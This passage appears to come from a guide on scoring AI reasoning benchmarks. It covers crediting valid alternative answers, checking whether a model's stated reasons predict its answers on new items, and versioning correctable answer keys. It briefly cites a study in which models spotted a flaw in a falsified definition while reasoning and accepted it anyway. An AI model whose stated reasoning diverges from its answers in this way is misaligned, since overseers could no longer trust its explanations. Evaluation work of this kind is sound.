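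Giving credit for reasonable alternatives keeps a model from losing points for a good answer missing from the answer key. If a computer can check the answers, it can accept every valid one, as PotARCin's programs do when a model produces its own pair of grids. Because any valid pair counted, models often produced the simplest one they could, so the tester may need to require some variety. If a person awards partial credit, as Berliner did, the tester should publish the scoring rule.

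Checking a model's reasons can catch right answers that come from wrong rules, but reading the explanation isn't enough. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes models that noticed a flaw in a falsified definition while reasoning and then accepted the definition anyway. A better check is to work out what the stated reason implies for a new item. In the puzzle about the middle color, the tester could give the same colors different numbers. If Claude really picks the second smallest number, its answer will often change, while a model that picks the middle color will give the same answer.

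The answer key should also be open to correction. When Mondorf and colleagues reviewed their computer-generated puzzles, they found inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples in 6.2 percent and corrected them before testing any models. People find other errors only after a benchmark is in use. Wen and colleagues designed ChessQA so that its questions and answer keys can change, and they number the versions so that people know which scores are comparable. After a correction, testers should rescore the earlier models as well. Otherwise a program like TD-Gammon would keep its low score for opening plays that experts later adopted.
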